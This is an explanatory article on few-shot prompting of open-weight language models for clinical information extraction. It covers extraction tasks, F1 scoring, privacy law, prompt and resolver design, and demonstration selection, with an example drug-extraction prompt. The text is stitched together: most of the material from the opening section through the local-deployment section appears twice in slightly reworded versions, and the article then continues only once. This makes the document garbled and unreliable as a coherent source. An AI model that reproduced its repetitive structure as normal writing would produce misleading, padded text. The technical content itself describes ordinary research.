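# Few-Shot Prompting of Open-Weight Language Models for Clinical Information Extraction

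## What clinical information extraction is and why hospitals use open-weight models

Clinical information extraction turns free clinical text, such as a discharge letter, into structured fields, such as diagnoses, drugs with doses, or test orders. Doctors record a great deal in prose that never reaches the coded fields of the electronic record. Researchers who need this information for a disease registry or a retrospective study mostly still have people read the notes and copy out the values, which Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)* as slow, costly and variable. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can then follow written instructions, could do much of this work. Many hospitals want a model that runs on their own machines and would rather not train it first. The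 accuracy of such a model with only instructions and a few examples depends a good deal on the task.

### Four tasks on one note

Take an invented clinic note:

> 62-year-old woman with paroxysmal atrial fibrillation. Start apixaban 5 mg twice daily. Continue metoprolol 25 mg twice daily. Aspirin stopped because of bruising. No chest pain. Repeat creatinine in two weeks.

Entity recognition finds the stretches of text that name something of interest and gives each a type. Here the problems are paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, bruising and chest pain, the drugs are apixaban, metoprolol and aspirin, and creatinine is a test. The patient does not have chest pain, however, and annotation schemes record this kind of information by attaching modifiers to entities. In *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024) labelled 1,588 notes with four types of entity and 16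 modifiers, including negation, severity and body location.

Relation extraction links entities to each other, such as 5 mg to apixaban and 25 mg to metoprolol. A system that finds every drug and dose but swaps the pairs produces a dangerous record. The links can also include more than dose. *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* (Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues, 2022) includes the example of a patient who took 325 mg of aspirin a day for three years after a TIA (a brief, stroke-like episode). Here a system should link the dose, frequency, duration and reason to aspirin.

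Document classification gives the whole text a single label. For the note above, the label might be whether the patient is on an anticoagulant (yes, apixaban). In *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters*, Warmer, Arzideh and colleagues (2026) at University Hospital Essen had models read letters from 650 liver-surgery cases. The models graded each case on the Clavien-Dindo scale, which ranks surgical complications by the treatment they required, up to grade V for death.

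Schema filling usually needs all of these skills at once. A schema is a fixed set of fields and allowed values, and for the drugs in the invented note the completed version looks like this:

| Drug | Dose | Frequency | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| apixaban | 5 mg | twice daily | active |
| metoprolol | 25 mg | twice daily | active |
| aspirin | not stated | not stated | discontinued |

If the status field allows only "active" and "discontinued", the model must record "stopped" as "discontinued". The note gives no dose for aspirin, so a model that enters 81 mg, a common tablet size, has invented the dose.

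### Prompting, fine-tuning and medical pretraining

A language model's output depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training, and on its prompt, which is the text it receives. Model names often include the parameter count. For example, Llama-3-8B has about 8 billion parameters.

A zero-shot prompt contains instructions but no solved examples: "List every drug in this note with its dose, frequency and status." A few-shot prompt adds one or more solved examples, called demonstrations, such as a different note followed by its correct table. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's parameters, so a demonstration affects only the answer to the prompt that contains it. Demonstrations also use up some of the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Partly for that reason, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, tested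 six models at Lausanne University Hospital with zero-shot prompts only.

In fine-tuning, developers run the model on labelled examples of the task and permanently adjust its parameters to bring its output closer to the labels. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computation needed by freezing the original model and training a small set of added parameters. Costs have fallen far enough that some models can be fine-tuned on a single ordinary graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models. *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models* (2025), the paper on the Strata software library, describes doing this with Llama-3.1 8B.

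Medical pretraining also changes a model's parameters, but it uses general medical text or questions rather than examples of the extraction task. Meditron3-Phi4, one of the models in the Lausanne test, is the general model Phi4 with this kind of further training. A user can still give it a zero-shot prompt, so "zero-shot" in a paper's results describes only the prompt, not how much medical training the model has had.

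### How researchers score the output

Researchers compare a model's output with labels from a human annotator. Precision is the share of extracted items that are right, and recall is the share of true items that the model found. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a good F1 by listing everything or by listing only the one drug it is sure of.

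Suppose a batch of notes contains 90 drugs and 10 test orders. A model returns 90 drugs, 81 of them correct, and 5 test orders, 3 of them correct.

| | In the notes | Returned | Right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 90 | 90 | 81 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Test orders | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Pooled | 100 | 95 | 84 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The micro-averaged F1, computed from the pooled counts, is 0.86. The macro-averaged F1 is 0.65, the plain mean of the category scores, 0.90 and 0.40. Some papers report a weighted F1, which averages the category scores in proportion to how common each category is; here it is 0.85. The model misses seven of ten test orders, and only the macro average is low enough to show this clearly.

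On real letters too, the four open-weight models in the Essen study (Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B and Ministral-3-8B) reached weighted F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.78 with a zero-shot prompt, but macro F1 scores of only 0.50 to 0.63. Of the 650 cases, 334 had no complication and only six had grade IVb, so the weighted score mostly reflects the easy majority of cases. The macro score is more relevant to a hospital that wants to monitor severe complications.

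F1 scores are also comparable only when they are averaged the same way. For finding names, dates and other identifiers in French notes, Xu and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.34 for the best zero-shot models, including Phi4, and 0.94 for CamemBERT, a much smaller French model fine-tuned on 3,010 of the hospital's own documents. But the plain average of CamemBERT's seven listed category scores is about 0.90, so the 0.94 probably gives common categories more weight. The plain average for Phi4 is 0.39, which still leaves a very large gap.

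Extracted items can be scored by exact or relaxed matching. Exact matching requires the correct type and boundaries, while relaxed matching requires the correct type but accepts any overlap. If the annotator marked "paroxysmal atrial fibrillation" and the model returned "atrial fibrillation", relaxed matching counts a hit, but exact matching counts two errors, one wrong item and one missed item.

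Exact-match accuracy, the share of documents in which every requested field is right, is a stricter measure than F1. If a model gets each of ten fields right 95% of the time, with independent errors, only about 60% of documents come out fully correct (0.95 to the tenth power). Exact-match accuracy is more useful than F1 to anyone who wants to load the output into a database without human review.

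Human labels contain errors, so many studies ask a second annotator to label some of the same documents and use the agreement between the two as a benchmark. In Essen, two senior surgeons graded the same 65 letters and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A model that disagrees with the first surgeon about as often as the second surgeon does may be near the limit of what the labels can measure.

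### From hand-written rules to prompts

The earliest extraction systems used hand-written rules, which combined patterns such as "a number followed by mg" with word lists and long sets of exceptions. Experts had to write and maintain these rules, which often failed in other hospitals or even other departments, where staff wrote differently, according to *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning* (2026). Competitions gave the field common test sets, and Hu and colleagues count eight of the ten i2b2/n2c2 challenges between 2006 and 2019 as extraction tasks. After 2018 the leading systems used BERT-type encoders, neural networks that represent each word in its context but do not generate free text. Researchers trained versions such as BioBERT and ClinicalBERT on biomedical and clinical writing, then fine-tuned them on labelled notes for each task. The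 results were good, but people with medical training had to label notes for every new task, and in several applications the models performed little or no better than classical methods such as logistic regression.

In 2022 Agrawal and colleagues showed that GPT-3, a general model with no specific clinical training, could extract clinical facts from text using only a prompt. In one test, the model had to identify the treatments compared in a trial from the abstract of the trial's paper. Zero-shot GPT-3 got 85% of 20 abstracts right, against 35% for PubMedBERT-CRF, an encoder fine-tuned on 4,800 labelled examples. When the team scored the same task word by word on 187 abstracts, the encoder did better, with an F1 of 0.69 to GPT-3's 0.61. GPT-3 was also a closed model that ran only on OpenAI's servers. The team could not run it on MIMIC, a widely used collection of intensive-care notes, because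 the data use agreement prohibited sending the notes there. After Meta released the weights of its first Llama model in February 2023, researchers could run a capable general model where the notes were kept. But Hu and colleagues observe that large models in zero-shot and few-shot use often do not beat a fine-tuned BERT.

### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard for open-source software, published a stricter definition for open-source AI in October 2024. It also requires developers to release the complete code for training and running the system. They don't have to release the training data, but they must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system (Kluwer Copyright Blog, *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition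 1.0*, 2025). Clinical papers regularly call Llama and Mistral models "open source" when only the weights are open.

The difference between open-weight and open-source models hardly matters for patient privacy, because a hospital needs only the weights to run a model on its own computers. It matters more for testing, because without a record of the training data, nobody outside the developer can rule out that the model was trained on the test notes, which would inflate its score. Agrawal and colleagues raised this concern about GPT-3 because their test notes were publicly accessible, and open weights alone do not remove it. Licences also vary. *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI* (Young, 2026) recounts the Open Source Initiative's objection that Llama's terms restricted commercial reuse, and describes the terms for DeepSeek and Qwen as less restrictive.

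### Why hospitals run models locally

Papers most often cite privacy law as the reason hospitals use open-weight models, though the law is less absolute than they tend to imply. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) makes a cloud provider that holds patient data for a hospital a "business associate" with legal duties of its own, even if the data are encrypted and the provider has no key, according to guidance from HHS, the US health department. The hospital may process patient data in the cloud once it has signed a contract with the provider, according to the American Medical Association's *5 things to know about HIPAA and cloud computing*. HIPAA therefore allows hospitals to use closed models with patient data if they have such a contract. In November 2026, ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* reported that a US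 healthcare organisation had cut off access to an outside AI tool after a physician entered information from more than 100 patient records.

Article 9 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), *Processing of special categories of personal data*, bans the processing of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care, public health or scientific research. Article 28 adds conditions for any outside firm that processes data on a hospital's behalf. These rules may change. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that member states agreed a negotiating position on amending the GDPR in October 2026. Their position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, but the final text had still to be negotiated.

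Hospitals and ethics boards often apply stricter rules than the law. *Extracting epilepsy‐related information from unstructured clinic letters using large language models* (2025), a British study, excluded every closed model that needed an internet connection. In Essen, Warmer and colleagues ran their four open-weight models on all 650 cases, but ran the closed models GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on only 50, in which they had replaced names, dates and places. The study therefore gathered less evidence about the closed models.

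Control over versions is a separate argument, and I would say a stronger one for research.

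## What clinical information extraction is and why hospitals use open-weight models

Clinical information extraction turns free clinical text, such as a discharge letter, into structured fields, such as diagnoses, drugs with doses, or test orders. Doctors record a great deal in prose that never reaches the coded fields of the electronic record. Researchers who need it for a disease registry or a retrospective study mostly still have people read the notes and copy out the values. Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, describe that work as labour-intensive, costly and variable. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can then follow written instructions, could do much of the reading. Many hospitals want a model that runs on their own machines and would rather not train it first.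 Such a model's accuracy with only instructions and a few examples depends a good deal on the task.

### Four tasks on one note

Take an invented clinic note:

> 62-year-old woman with paroxysmal atrial fibrillation. Start apixaban 5 mg twice daily. Continue metoprolol 25 mg twice daily. Aspirin stopped because of bruising. No chest pain. Repeat creatinine in two weeks.

Entity recognition finds the stretches of text that name something of interest and gives each a type. Here the problems are paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, bruising and chest pain, the drugs are apixaban, metoprolol and aspirin, and creatinine is a test. The note mentions chest pain, but the patient does not have it, so extracting the entity alone would be misleading. Annotation schemes deal with this by attaching modifiers to entities. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, labelled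 1,588 notes with four types of entity and 16 modifiers, including negation, severity and body location.

Relation extraction links entities to each other, such as the 5 mg dose to apixaban and the 25 mg dose to metoprolol. A system that finds every drug and dose but swaps the pairs produces a dangerous record. The links can also cover much more than dose. *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* (Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient who took 325 mg of aspirin a day for three years for a TIA (a brief, stroke-like episode). From that sentence, a system should link a dose, a frequency, a duration and a reason to aspirin.

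Document classification gives the whole text a single label. The note above, for example, could be labeled "yes" for anticoagulant use because the patient takes apixaban. In *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters*, Warmer, Arzideh and colleagues (2026) used models to grade 650 liver-surgery cases at University Hospital Essen from their discharge letters. The models used the Clavien-Dindo scale, which ranks surgical complications by the treatment they required, up to grade V for death.

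Schema filling usually needs all of these skills at once. A schema is a fixed set of fields and allowed values, and for the drugs in the invented note the completed version looks like this:

| Drug | Dose | Frequency | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| apixaban | 5 mg | twice daily | active |
| metoprolol | 25 mg | twice daily | active |
| aspirin | not stated | not stated | discontinued |

If the status field allows only "active" and "discontinued", the model has to record "stopped" as "discontinued". The note gives no dose for aspirin, so a model that enters 81 mg, a common tablet size, has invented the dose.

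### Prompting, fine-tuning and medical pretraining

A language model's output depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training, and on its prompt, which is the text it receives. Model names often include the parameter count. For example, Llama-3-8B has about 8 billion parameters.

A zero-shot prompt contains instructions but no solved examples: "List every drug in this note with its dose, frequency and status." A few-shot prompt adds one or more solved examples, called demonstrations, such as a different note followed by its correct table. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's parameters, so a demonstration affects only the answer to the prompt that contains it. Demonstrations also use up some of the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, which is partly why *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026) tested six models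 at Lausanne University Hospital with zero-shot prompts only.

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters. Developers run the model on labelled examples of the task and adjust its parameters to bring its output closer to the labels, and the changes remain after training. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant that takes less computation, they freeze the original model and train a small set of added parameters. The computation required has fallen far enough that the developers of the Strata software library fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on a single ordinary graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models, in *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models* (2025).

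Medical pretraining also changes the model's parameters, but it uses general medical text or questions, with no examples of the extraction task. Meditron3-Phi4, one of the models in the Lausanne test, is the general model Phi4 with this kind of further training. Users can still give it a zero-shot prompt, so "zero-shot" in a paper's results describes only the prompt, not how much medical training the model has had.

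### How researchers score the output

Researchers compare a model's output with labels from a human annotator. Precision is the share of extracted items that are right, and recall is the share of true items that the model found. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean is close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot get a good F1 by listing everything or by listing only the drug that is easiest to spot.

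Suppose a batch of notes contains 90 drugs and 10 test orders. A model returns 90 drugs, of which 81 are correct, and 5 test orders, of which 3 are correct.

| | In the notes | Returned | Right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 90 | 90 | 81 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Test orders | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Pooled | 100 | 95 | 84 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The micro-averaged F1, computed from the pooled counts, is 0.86. The macro-averaged F1 is the plain mean of the two category scores, 0.90 and 0.40, which is 0.65. Some papers report a weighted F1, which averages the category scores in proportion to how common each category is; here it is 0.85. The model misses seven of ten test orders, and only the macro average is low enough to draw attention to this.

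The same thing happens with real letters. In the Essen study, the four open-weight models (Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B and Ministral-3-8B) reached weighted F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.78 with a zero-shot prompt, but macro F1 scores of only 0.50 to 0.63. Of the 650 cases, 334 had no complication and six had grade IVb, so the weighted score mostly reflects the uncomplicated majority. The macro score matters more to a hospital that wants to monitor severe complications.

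Readers also have to check that two scores are averaged the same way. On finding names, dates and other identifiers in French notes, Xu and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.34 for the best zero-shot models, including Phi4, and 0.94 for CamemBERT, a much smaller French model fine-tuned on 3,010 of the hospital's own documents. But the seven category scores they list for CamemBERT average about 0.90, so the 0.94 is probably an average that gives common categories more weight. Phi4's category scores average 0.39, so the gap is large either way.

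Scores also depend on the matching rule. Exact matching requires an extracted item to have the correct type and boundaries. Relaxed matching accepts any overlap if the type is correct. If the annotator marked "paroxysmal atrial fibrillation" and the model returned "atrial fibrillation", relaxed matching counts this as correct, while exact matching counts two errors, one wrong item and one missed item.

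Exact-match accuracy is stricter still. It is the share of documents in which every requested field is correct. If a schema has ten fields and a model gets each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, only about 60% of documents will be fully correct (0.95 to the tenth power). This measure matters more than F1 to anyone who wants to load the output into a database without human review.

Human labels contain errors, so many studies ask a second annotator to label some of the same documents and use the agreement between the two as a benchmark. In Essen, two senior surgeons graded the same 65 letters and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. A model that disagrees with the first surgeon about as often as the second surgeon does may be near the limit of what the labels can measure.

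### From hand-written rules to prompts

Early extraction systems relied on hand-written patterns, such as "a number followed by mg", along with word lists and long sets of exceptions. Experts had to write and maintain the rules, which often broke at another hospital, or even in another department, where staff wrote differently, according to *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning* (2026). Shared competitions gave the field common test sets. Hu and colleagues count eight of the ten i2b2/n2c2 challenges between 2006 and 2019 as extraction tasks. After 2018 the leading systems used BERT-type encoders, neural networks that represent each word in its context but do not generate free text. Researchers trained versions such as BioBERT and ClinicalBERT on biomedical and clinical writing, then fine-tuned them on labelled notes for each task. The results were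 good, but every new task needed new labels from people with medical training, and in several applications the encoders improved little or not at all on classical methods such as logistic regression.

In 2022 Agrawal and colleagues showed that GPT-3, a general model from OpenAI with no specific clinical training, could extract clinical facts from a prompt alone. One of their tests asked which treatments a trial compared, given the abstract of the trial's paper. Zero-shot GPT-3 got 85% of 20 abstracts right, against 35% for PubMedBERT-CRF, an encoder fine-tuned on 4,800 labelled examples. The ranking reversed when they scored the task word by word on 187 abstracts, with an F1 of 0.69 for the encoder and 0.61 for GPT-3. GPT-3 was also a closed model that ran only on OpenAI's servers. The data use agreement for MIMIC, a widely used collection of intensive-care notes, ruled out sending the notes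 there, so the team could not run GPT-3 on them. Meta released the weights of its first Llama model in February 2023, and researchers could then run a capable general model where the notes were stored. However, Hu and colleagues observe that large models used zero-shot or few-shot often do not beat a fine-tuned BERT.

### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard for open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024 that also requires developers to release the complete code for training and running the system. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) explains that developers don't have to release the training data, but must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially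 equivalent system. Clinical papers regularly call Llama and Mistral models "open source" when only the weights are open.

The difference hardly matters for patient privacy, because a hospital needs only the weights to run a model on site. It matters more for testing. Without a record of the training data, nobody outside the developer can rule out that the model was trained on the test notes, which would inflate its score. Agrawal and colleagues raised this worry about GPT-3, since their test notes were publicly accessible, and releasing a model's weights does not by itself resolve it. Licences also vary. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI*, recounts the Open Source Initiative's objection that Llama's terms prohibited commercial reuse, and describes the terms for DeepSeek and Qwen as less restrictive.

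### Why hospitals run models locally

Privacy law is usually the first reason given for using open-weight models, though it is less absolute than clinical papers tend to imply. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital process patient data in the cloud once it has signed a contract with the provider, according to the American Medical Association's *5 things to know about HIPAA and cloud computing*. Hospitals can therefore use closed models under such a contract. A cloud provider that holds patient data for a hospital is a "business associate" with legal duties of its own, even if it stores only encrypted data and has no key, according to guidance from HHS, the US health department. The harder problem may be staff who use outside tools on their own. A US healthcare organisation cut off access to an AI decision-support tool after a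 physician entered information from more than 100 patient records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026).

Article 9 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) (GDPR) bans the processing of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care, public health or scientific research. Article 28 adds conditions for any outside firm that processes data on a hospital's behalf. These rules may change. In October 2026, EU member states agreed on a negotiating position for amending the GDPR that would keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The final text had yet to be negotiated.

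Many research teams rule out closed models. *Extracting epilepsy‐related information from unstructured clinic letters using large language models* (2025), a British study, excluded every closed model that needed an internet connection. In Essen, Warmer and colleagues ran the four open-weight models on all 650 cases, but ran the closed models GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on only 50, after replacing names, dates and places. Because of privacy rules, the study therefore gathered less evidence about the closed models.

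Control over versions is another reason to use open-weight models, and perhaps a stronger one for research. The vendor of a hosted model can update or withdraw it. If the model changes halfway through extracting a registry's records, researchers may mistake the effect for a clinical trend. A hospital that stores the weights itself can keep the same version and settings for years and rerun an old extraction to check it. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (2026) lists control over data and versions as the advantage of local open-weight models, and the need for substantial infrastructure as the drawback. A fine-tuned encoder gives the same control on consumer-grade hardware.

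Local models are not clearly cheaper than closed ones. Hospitals pay for each use of a closed model, while a local model needs hardware up front, and the amount varies widely. The Essen team used four Nvidia H100 GPUs for Qwen3-235B and a single workstation card for Ministral-3-8B. Among the fine-tuned models Hu and colleagues tested, Llama-3-70B needed two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and the BERT models processed notes 5 to 28 times faster than the Llama models. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes a well-equipped European hospital that runs Qwen3-235B on its own premises, inside its record system. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information, summarise and draft notes.

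Many hospitals have far less computing hardware. The Lausanne team had three GPUs with 24 GB each, so it had to move part of the model weights into ordinary memory and left 70-billion-parameter models out of its test. Limits like these explain why so much of the clinical evidence concerns models of roughly 8 to 24 billion parameters. Those models' scores may understate how well a 235-billion-parameter model would do with the same prompt, but a good score from the larger model does not help a hospital that cannot run it.

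## How a few-shot extraction prompt is built

A few-shot extraction prompt is ordinary text. The one below is for extracting a drug table. Its single demonstration is the apixaban note with its finished table, and the new note near the end, also invented, is about a man with diabetes.

```
You extract medication data from clinic notes.

For each drug, give four fields:
drug: the name as written in the note
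dose: the amount taken each time, with its unit
frequency: how often the patient takes it
status: "active" or "discontinued"

Rules:
- Copy doses and frequencies from the note. If the note gives none,
  write "not stated".
- Status is "active" if the note starts or continues the drug, and
  "discontinued" if the note stops it or puts it on hold.
- Leave out allergies and drugs the patient declined.
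- If the note mentions no drugs, return an empty list.

Example note: 62-year-old woman with paroxysmal atrial fibrillation.
Start apixaban 5 mg twice daily. Continue metoprolol 25 mg twice daily.
Aspirin stopped because of bruising. No chest pain. Repeat creatinine
in two weeks.
Example output:
[{"drug": "apixaban", "dose": "5 mg", "frequency": "twice daily",
  "status": "active"},
 {"drug": "metoprolol", "dose": "25 mg", "frequency": "twice daily",
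  "status": "active"},
 {"drug": "aspirin", "dose": "not stated", "frequency": "not stated",
  "status": "discontinued"}]

Note: 71-year-old man with type 2 diabetes. Allergic to penicillin.
Continue metformin 500 mg twice daily. Glipizide stopped after two
episodes of low blood sugar. Declined a statin.

Return only a JSON list in the same format as the example output.
```

JSON is a plain-text format that software can read easily. Each pair of curly brackets holds one drug, and each field inside has a name and a value.

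### From the role to the output format

The first line of many published prompts gives the model a role. Mouheb, Pomp and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports*, extracted 30 fields from Dutch reports at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam with a prompt that begins "You are a system designed to structure free-text radiology reports." The evidence on whether such a line helps is mixed.

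The field definitions describe the schema in words. Some fields have a closed list of allowed values, like status above, and others take free text, like dose. *Assessing Large Language Models for Structured Medical Order Extraction* (2025) uses a schema with both kinds. Each medical order has a type (medication, lab, imaging or follow-up), a description, a reason, and the numbers of the speaker turns that support it. Software can check that the type is one of the four and that the turn numbers exist, but it can't check the description or the reason in this way.

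Mouheb and colleagues wrote the definition of each field into the empty JSON template that the model fills in. For the Fazekas score, a rating of white-matter damage from 0 to 3, the model should return the higher score if the report scores the two sides of the brain separately, the average if it gives a range such as 1–2, and "missing" if it never mentions the score.

Rules for hard cases settle questions on which careful readers could disagree, such as whether a drug on hold is still active. Agrawal and colleagues point out that annotators' guidelines are often several pages long. A prompt seldom includes all of that detail. In their tests, GPT-3 gave a duration as "X weeks" where the annotators had marked "for X weeks", a trivial difference that counts as an error under exact matching.

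A prompt has to handle notes that contain nothing to extract. Agrawal and colleagues first asked GPT-3 for a list of discontinued medications, "if any". When a note contained two active drugs and no discontinued ones, the model usually listed an active drug anyway. The team avoided this by asking for all the drugs at once, each with its status. Telling the model when to return nothing can also lead it to reject valid notes. Mouheb and colleagues instructed Llama 3.1 70B to return an empty form if the input was not a valid radiology report. Every input was a real report, yet with a zero-shot prompt the model returned an empty form for an average of 13 of the roughly 470 reports in each test set.

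The demonstration comes next. The one above includes both allowed statuses and a drug with no dose, which are the cases a model is most likely to format in its own way.

The new note follows, laid out like the note in the demonstration. Some teams give the model one sentence at a time instead of a whole note. Win, Basilakis and colleagues (2026) did this with hospital discharge summaries in *Beyond the Basics*, and Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026) did it with dental notes in *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*. Short inputs leave more room for demonstrations and keep other parts of the note from interfering. However, a model given a single sentence cannot link a drug to a reason the doctor gave three sentences earlier.

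The last line of the prompt specifies the output format. JSON suits tables of drugs or test orders. Win and colleagues instead asked the model to repeat the input sentence with each entity marked inside it, which lets the code recover the exact position of every item. The model may ignore a format instruction, but constrained decoding enforces the format by limiting the model's choice of next word at each step to words that fit the schema. Corso, Peppoloni and colleagues used it on Italian lung-cancer records in *Combining Clinician Expertise with Prompt Engineering enhances Small Language Models Reliability* (2025).

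### From raw output to a table

The prompt above might produce this raw output, which is invented but has two common flaws:

```
Here is the medication list:
[{"drug": "metformin", "dose": "500 mg", "frequency": "twice daily",
  "status": "active"},
 {"drug": "Glipizide", "dose": "not stated", "frequency": "not stated",
  "status": "stopped"}]
```

The model added an opening sentence and used a status that the schema does not allow. The resolver, the code that turns this text into the schema, discards everything before the first square bracket and reads the JSON. It then puts the drug names in lower case and uses a short list of synonyms to change "stopped" to "discontinued". The parsed output is a clean table:

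| Drug | Dose | Frequency | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| metformin | 500 mg | twice daily | active |
| glipizide | not stated | not stated | discontinued |

A good resolver also checks that every drug name and dose appears in the note. This catches a dose the model made up, but not a misreading. If the model had listed penicillin as an active drug, the entry would have passed because the word "penicillin" is in the note.

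How the code handles unreadable output affects the score. In *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the parser took the first valid piece of JSON it found and ignored any text around it. If it found none, it recorded an empty list, which counted as "no symptoms". A model that gave the right answer in the wrong format therefore scored the same as a model that found nothing. Mouheb and colleagues labelled out-of-range values, such as a Fazekas score of 5, as "invalid", which keeps this kind of failure visible.

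### Guided prompts

The word "resolver" comes from Agrawal and colleagues' work with GPT-3. Nobody would now choose that model for this task, but the team's way of dividing the work between prompt and code is still in use. They wrote the resolver as a function:

R(x, a, f(p(x, a)))

Here x is the note, a is any side information (such as which abbreviation to expand), p is the prompt template filled in with both, and f is the model's text output. The resolver receives both the note and the output, so it can check the output against the note. In the paper's example, the note reads "switched Advil for Tylenol", the model returns "Tylenol and Advil", and the resolver turns this into a list of two drug names.

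The resolver's length depends on how consistent the output format is. Given a zero-shot prompt for drugs and their status, GPT-3 sometimes separated the drugs with commas and sometimes with new lines. It wrote the status after a colon in some answers and in parentheses in others, and in a few it grouped the drugs under status headings. The resolver needed 32 lines of code to handle these formats.

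The team addressed this with a guided prompt, which contains one demonstration with its output in the desired format to steer the model to answer in that format. This shortened the drug resolver from 32 lines to 8. The demonstration also raised precision from 0.83 to 0.92 and recall from 0.87 to 0.90, partly because the zero-shot outputs had included non-drugs, such as a procedure.

Agrawal and colleagues then tested whether the demonstration had to be correct. The task was to identify what a pronoun in a clinical note referred to. They ran GPT-3 with a zero-shot prompt, with a correct demonstration, and with one whose answer was a wrong noun phrase picked at random from the preceding text. They averaged the one-shot results over five demonstrations.

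| GPT-3 prompt | Resolver length | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 50 lines | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| One-shot, wrong answer | 1 line | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| One-shot, correct answer | 1 line | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The wrong demonstration worked as well as the correct one. Most of the benefit came from showing GPT-3 the format, which led it to quote the note instead of paraphrasing it or replying that the antecedent was unclear.

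In the test on drug status, though, the content of the demonstration had some effect. The schema allowed "active", "discontinued" and "neither", and when the demonstration contained no drug marked "neither", GPT-3 rarely used that label. Accuracy rose from 0.85 with a zero-shot prompt to 0.89, but macro F1, which gives the rare label the same weight as the others, fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Demonstrations that covered all three labels brought macro F1 to 0.71. When the team shuffled those labels so that many were wrong, it was 0.66. Scores varied by about 0.03 between demonstrations, so the harm from wrong labels is uncertain, but the benefit of showing every allowed value is clearer.

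Small open-weight models can copy the demonstration's answer instead of extracting anything new. Balachandran, Durgapraveen and colleagues (2025), in *EXL Health AI Lab at MEDIQA-OE 2025*, saw this sometimes with the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's medically pretrained model. With the prompt above, such a model could put apixaban in the diabetic man's record. The check that each drug name occurs in the note would remove it.

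### Choosing the demonstrations

The simplest method is to pick a few demonstrations by hand and use them in every prompt. The alternative is to choose new ones for each note, either at random or by retrieving the labelled notes most similar to it.

Mouheb and colleagues compared these methods on 947 brain MRI reports from a memory clinic. They split the reports in half at random ten times, taking demonstrations from one half and testing Llama 3.1 70B on the other. Each few-shot prompt contained three demonstrations. For each split, they chose the fixed set by hand to cover common values, rare cases and missing information.

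They measured similarity in two ways. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two reports share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "No infarcts, three microbleeds" and "No infarcts, two microbleeds" share three of their five distinct words, so their similarity is 0.6. The other method turns each report into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the angle between the two lists.

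| Llama 3.1 70B | Zero-shot | Random | Fixed | Word overlap | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fazekas score | 94% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Splinter infarcts present | 66% | 75% | 80% | 86% | 82% |
| Number of infarcts | 66% | 73% | 76% | 81% | 78% |
| Number of microbleeds | 80% | 92% | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| Empty outputs per test set | 13.0 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

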